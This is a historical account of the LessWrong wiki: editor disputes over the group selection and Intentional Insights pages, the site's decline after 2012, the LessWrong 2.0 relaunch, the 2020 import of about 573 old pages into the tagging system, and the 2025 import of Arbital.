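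### Disputes between editors

Unlike the removal of spam, the removal of other edits could cause disagreement. In September 2011 PhilGoetz complained that the entry on group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits that help a group at the individual's expense, was biased and offensive. He had added several points defending group selection at the end of the entry. Yudkowsky removed them and left a link to PhilGoetz's post on the subject, explaining that the opinion was not common enough to deserve more space. PhilGoetz emailed to ask which points were wrong, but Yudkowsky declined to answer. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had given up debating PhilGoetz years before LessWrong existed.

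The user jimrandomh believed this was the wiki's first edit war between humans, and said the wiki had no procedure for settling one. Other users mostly criticised PhilGoetz's approach. ArisKatsaris argued that if an article is wrong, an editor should correct it rather than add a section at the end arguing the opposite. wedrifid wanted to keep original research off the wiki, but Douglas_Knight replied that the points had all come from an article PhilGoetz had already published on the blog. The 2009 guidelines said new arguments should start on the blog.

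JenniferRM proposed settling such disputes by auction. Each side would secretly bid karma, and the higher bidder would control the page for, say, six months and give the other side the average of the two bids. LessWrong had no way to transfer karma, so nobody could try it.

PhilGoetz asked who owned the site and set its rules. Yudkowsky answered, "This is still a benevolent dictatorship." A user called matt explained that his company, TrikeApps, paid for and maintained the servers on behalf of Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, and generally did what Yudkowsky told it to. Neither described any rules for editors. jimrandomh said anyone could write some, as long as the rules were reasonable, nobody objected, and they didn't affect an ongoing dispute.

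A second dispute began on 29 November 2015, over the page on Intentional Insights, an organisation that promoted rational thinking to the public. Its co-founder, Gleb Tsipursky, had created the page in March and updated it occasionally. The user VoiceOfRa removed it twice in two days, and Tsipursky restored it both times. About a week later, Richard Kennaway asked a moderator to step in. He wrote that he did not care whether the page existed, but did care about standards for editing the wiki.

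Nancy Lebovitz, who moderated the blog but had used the wiki only a little, couldn't find the page's earlier history and wondered whether the wiki was broken or had been hacked. The missing edits were under a page called "Delete". In ordinary MediaWiki only administrators can delete a page, but other users can rename one, and its history then moves to the new name. VoiceOfRa had probably renamed the page "Delete", so Tsipursky's restored copy started a second history under the old title. gjm blamed the confusion on this odd method of deletion and on settings that let browsers show out-of-date copies, and saw no sign of hacking.

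When asked for a reason, VoiceOfRa replied that Tsipursky was using the article to promote his own organisation, whose "rationality" looked dubious. Another critic thought the wiki should not consist of press releases and wanted to bar people from editing articles about themselves. Tsipursky said he felt attacked. He and VoiceOfRa had already quarrelled on the blog, where VoiceOfRa accused him of relying on his credentials as a historian and Tsipursky objected to personal attacks. Tsipursky's karma had fallen from 1,009 to 838 within days, and he suspected that somebody was voting from several accounts. One commenter thought a sharp split in opinion among readers could also explain the odd voting.

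gjm, who regarded the removal as vandalism, tried to end the dispute with a new version that described the organisation's aims and the criticisms of it. Tsipursky accepted this text. jimrandomh did not think it was neutral, because it repeated words like "creepy" and "lowbrow", and wrote a milder one. gjm defended conveying how strongly the critics felt but was content with the replacement. jimrandomh also remarked that hardly anyone would have seen the page without the argument about it, and worried more about what such fights did to people's motivation.

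Then Elo rewrote the page again. Tsipursky asked why, saying that Lebovitz had approved jimrandomh's version. Lebovitz answered that she still liked that version better, but that she was not in charge of the wiki and liking a text was not the same as approving it. A user called Lumifer added that wikis had no approved versions and that nobody needed permission to change a page.

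## How the wiki declined and was moved into the new LessWrong

LessWrong's readership was already in general decline when editors were arguing over Intentional Insights in late 2015. In *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)*, Issa Rice examined Google Analytics figures from Kaj Sotala and found that the decline began in early 2012.

The wiki's own account, *History of Less Wrong*, begins a little later, around 2013, when many core members stopped posting. It says that Yudkowsky's institute had enough support by then for him to concentrate on research. The Center for Applied Rationality was developing and teaching reasoning techniques, mostly offline, and the community around San Francisco was growing. Prominent writers had moved to their own blogs, where they didn't have to ask whether a subject suited LessWrong. An earlier draft in the page's revision history attributed most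 of this to Yudkowsky. Under the heading "Eliezer's withdrawal", it said that he left between June and October 2013 and that his departure prompted the others to leave. The revised version is more plausible, since a departure in mid-2013 can't explain a fall in traffic that started in early 2012.

The history page also gives LessWrong's peak as "over 15,000 pageviews a day", which looks too low. Rice's total of 52.2 million page views over nearly eight years averages about 18,200 a day, and the peak must have been higher. The 15,000 figure may be for visits, which averaged about 6,900 a day.

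Vaniver (2015), in *LessWrong 2.0*, gave two more reasons for the decline. The first was that LessWrong, like a booster rocket, was no longer needed once it had done its job, which was to win Yudkowsky's institute the money and publicity it needed. The second was that its users had run short of things to say about rationality by about 2012. Vaniver also quoted a reader who had found only seven users with more than 100 karma from the previous 30 days.

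Vaniver remarked in passing that every post promoted since April 2015 seemed meant to direct readers' attention to something, such as an event or a fundraiser. A concept needed a promoted post before it could have a wiki entry, so if Vaniver was right, hardly any new idea had qualified in about eight months. Editors could still improve the old entries.

### Plans for a revival

Vaniver thought LessWrong could either become good again at sharing news, welcoming newcomers and organising meetups, or stop accepting posts and comments and become an archive. He leaned heavily towards the archive. Under that plan, the wiki would probably stay open, and LessWrong's landing page would send visitors to a wiki page listing where everyone had gone. He also thought something like Wikipedia would suit newcomers better than a blog, because a tree of related concepts doesn't need a separate author for each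 branch.

The blog stayed open, and the wiki did not take over from it. The last part of the history page, which describes the site "as of 2016", says the wiki had "low traction" and suggests reorganising it around what people still used "rather than its former glories". Chris Monteiro, who edited as Deku-shrub, probably wrote much of the page before October 2017, the date given for it on the EA Forum, a sister community's site. The same part of the page contains the garbled sentence "The forum's stands, but submissions are down." An earlier version had referred to the forum's "karmic barrier to entry", but somebody deleted those words without fixing the rest of the sentence, and nobody corrected it while the wiki was in use.

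Some people still used the wiki for planning. *Less Wrong 2016 strategy proposal* (Elo and Deku-shrub, 2016), from September 2016, was a draft statement of the site's direction based on a Google document. The first version was about 360 characters long. The proposal aimed to promote rationality in practice through activities such as local groups, social meetups and "dojos", or training sessions. Two days after Monteiro created the page, Elo removed a public-facing blog from the proposal, with the note "That's not really a goal."

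Monteiro returned to the subject in mid-2017, asking in a post what should happen next with the wiki. He was a cybercrime researcher who also ran H+Pedia, a wiki about transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities through technology. He had been trying on and off for almost two years to understand LessWrong, and admitted he had avoided reading the Sequences from end to end. He had already written several introductory and navigation pages, and thought the easiest work was done.

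Monteiro suggested a wiki page for every blog post, with labels for its theme, importance, length, quality and author. In 2009, PeerInfinity had offered to create pages for posts, but Yudkowsky had asked him not to. Monteiro also wanted to index the "diaspora", the writers and readers now spread across Twitter, Tumblr, Reddit, Facebook and personal blogs. His third suggestion was to polish LessWrong's ideas until journalists noticed them. The paperclip maximizer was already known elsewhere, but "Murder Gandhi", a thought experiment about a pacifist who takes money to become slightly more willing to kill, was not.

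Readers were friendly but not eager to start. One called a page for every post "an insane amount of work" and thought it might be slightly more manageable if editors covered only posts with at least 50 karma. Monteiro disagreed, according to LessWrong's *All of Deku-shrub's Comments + Replies*, because labelling a post takes far less effort than summarising it once you know the syntax. Someone else raised a more serious objection, that people should improve the old ideas instead of condensing them, since nobody seemed to know which ones the community still accepted. One reply was that plenty of people can write a good summary without being able to advance the theory. Another commenter liked the project because it would be useful even if it were only half finished.

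Much of the thread was about other things, including whether a website carrying the Sequences would load in Firefox. In a small dispute over Monteiro's word "rationalistsphere", a user called Raemon pointed out that the umbrella term was meant to include people who would not call themselves rationalists, so "rationalsphere" made more sense. Monteiro's entry, *Rationalist Movement* by Deku-shrub and Bloom, gives both words. According to a later note there, it was last properly edited in December 2017.

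### New software for the blog, but not for the wiki

By then the blog had a new site. In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*, Vaniver (2017) announced that anyone could open an account there from 20 September, and credited Oliver Habryka with most of the recent work. The developers had copied over the old blog's database, but not its passwords. After the beta, users with more than 1,000 karma would vote on whether to switch to the new site. If they voted no, LessWrong would probably become an archive after all.

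Habryka thought LessWrong's biggest problem was that people could not build on each other's ideas. He compared the community to a version of physics with no journals, no textbook publishers and a single textbook that was about ten years old. In 2009 one commenter had wanted the wiki to be the community's textbook, but Habryka's published plan did not mention the wiki. He proposed to solve the problem with collections of posts, which any user could assemble and others could vote on.

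While the team was preparing the move, a commenter asked what would happen to the "useful content" on the old wiki. The commenter thought the team should at least ask TrikeApps, which ran the old servers, for a copy made with MediaWiki's own tools.

The relaunched blog had full-time developers for the first time, and activity recovered and then held steady, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*. The wiki stayed on MediaWiki, and its pages slowly went out of date. In June 2019, LessWrong's new FAQ recommended the old FAQ on the wiki for its "excellent information", but warned that nobody had kept it current.

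People kept reading the wiki, however. In September 2020 the team reported that the old wiki still received about 2,000 page views a day. The team gave no figure for edits and said only that the wiki had far less activity than the main site. A reference site can keep its readers long after it has lost most of its editors, because an entry on a topic like the planning fallacy can stay accurate for years without edits. The pages about LessWrong itself went out of date much faster.

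### Tags and the import

LessWrong's developers had meanwhile built a tagging system that served much of the purpose of concept pages. Users of LessWrong 2.0 apply tags to posts, and each tag has its own page with an editable description above the list of posts. The team published instructions and appealed for volunteers on 28 July 2020, according to LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging*. The volunteers eventually tagged every post with at least 25 karma.

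On the old concept pages, someone had to add each new post by hand. Tagging a post adds it to the tag's list automatically, and readers can vote on how relevant the post is. Tagging is also much less work than editing an article. However, the new tags had little text compared with the eleven years of writing on the wiki.

Ruben Bloom, a team member who posts as Ruby, went through about 600 old pages and decided what to do with each. The team then imported 573 of them, containing 266,000 words. The average page had about 464 words, consistent with Yudkowsky's original limit of one screen. The typical entry was probably shorter, because the average includes long pages such as the yearly lists of summaries.

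The old front page gives a slightly lower total, 564 articles. MediaWiki's article counter normally excludes pages about the site itself, and the import included at least two of those, which may explain some of the difference.

Ruby, in *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*, sorted the pages into three types.

| Type | Pages | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tag | 76 | 13% | Applause Light, Luminosity, Group Selection |
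| Merged with an existing tag | 111 | 19% | Newcomb's Problem, Akrasia, Paperclip Maximizer |
| Wiki-only | 386 | 67% | Omega, Jargon, Sequences |

A wiki-only page looks like a tag page, but users can't apply it to posts. Ruby chose this type when an idea was not notable enough for a tag, when the page was not about a concept in the usual sense, or when it overlapped heavily with another page. For example, the old wiki had overlapping pages called "Evolution", "Evolution as Alien God", "Stupidity of Evolution" and "Slowness of Evolution". As four separate tags, they would have cluttered searches and left people unsure which to apply. Ruby wanted one tag for each such cluster, with links to the narrower pages. An administrator could later turn a wiki-only page into a tag by changing one checkbox.

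The team intended to turn the old wiki off eventually, so Ruby kept anything with substance even if it fitted the new site badly. This is why the list includes "Frustrated Lesswrong Guy" and "Puzzle Game Index". Software apparently capitalised nearly every word in the list, which produced "I Don'T Know" and "Yudkowsky's 84Th Law".

The software copied the pages and their revision histories. When a tag already existed, it put the old page's history before the tag's own but left the tag's current text unchanged. In these 111 cases, someone had to read both versions and combine them. Someone also had to repair broken links, update facts and tag posts. Volunteers could see on a dashboard which pages still needed attention, and could talk to the team on Slack. At one point 75 merges remained. The team later announced that the import was complete, after dozens of hours of cleanup.

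Opening paragraphs needed special care because the new site shows them in a preview when a reader hovers over a link. Readers could now get a definition without leaving the post, which removed the extra click that Yudkowsky had worried about in 2009.

The old layout rules also had to change. A volunteer asked whether tag pages should keep their hand-picked lists of posts, now that the software produced its own. Ruby advised keeping a list only if it contained the best posts on the subject, such as the one that introduced the term. Related entries, which the old style guide put near the bottom, would go near the top so people could find them quickly.

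### Missing pages and hidden text

The arrangement confused people at first. One user asked where the wiki was now and how to create a page, and a member of the team conceded that things were "slightly messy". The team also didn't have a name for the combination yet. They liked "twiki", but another wiki product already used that name and readers weren't sure how to pronounce it. After a poll, the team settled on "Wiki-Tag".

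Another user noticed that some old entries had not been imported, and gave "Adversarial process" as an example. Ruby couldn't see a reason for leaving it out, found no decision about it in the planning spreadsheet, took the blame and offered to import it. The published list has "Adversarial Collaboration" but not "Adversarial Process", though somebody may have added the page later. A second team member was less accommodating about the remaining entries, calling some of them "pretty random and low-quality", but promised those pages would stay accessible.

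The same user also complained that merging had hidden text. The tag page for "Dark Arts", which covers manipulative ways of persuading people, lacked the old entry's passage on persuasive technology, and "Groupthink" had lost a discussion of what it means to call an online group a community. The user suggested moving such material to separate wiki-only pages, since people who only wanted to label a post did not need it. The team preferred to keep everything on a subject on one page, however long, and to put the later part behind a "Read More" button. They explained that most of the missing text was on pages nobody had merged yet. The revision history made it look, wrongly, as if someone had removed the text on purpose.

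### What survives

The old wiki was still online in October 2025, at old-wiki.lesswrong.com. Its front page has a notice calling the wiki a historical artifact, but the text below still encourages visitors to work on unfinished articles: "Don't be shy, get in there." The original address, wiki.lesswrong.com, now leads to the new site's versions of the pages.

The imported revision histories are the most useful part for tracing how an entry developed, and they continue past the import. Editors have since retitled the "Today" section of the history page "The view from 2016" and added that activity peaked in 2011–13 and was lowest in 2016–17. Part of an old discussion page also survives, because an editor copied it into LessWrong's page on the rationalist movement.

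Old descriptions of LessWrong were harder to reuse. One user had hoped to recommend an imported introduction to newcomers but found it unsuitable, then discovered that the team had already written a better one. The wiki's old introduction is now labeled as dating from 2015, with a note directing new readers to the replacement.

In February 2025 the team used the same system to rescue Arbital, a separate site for explaining difficult ideas. Yudkowsky had written much of it, mostly about how to make advanced AI safe. Habryka had once put off work on LessWrong for months in the vague hope that Arbital would solve the same problems. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team moved Arbital's public pages to LessWrong with help from Yudkowsky's institute, and substantially redesigned the wiki and tag pages at the same time. The change also allowed new pages in the wiki-only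 format, which had previously been used only for old ones.

Yudkowsky alone had written about 250,000 words on Arbital, nearly as many as the team had imported from the entire LessWrong Wiki. Anyone may still propose changes to these pages, but the team set a much higher standard for edits to the best pages, especially pages written in one author's voice.
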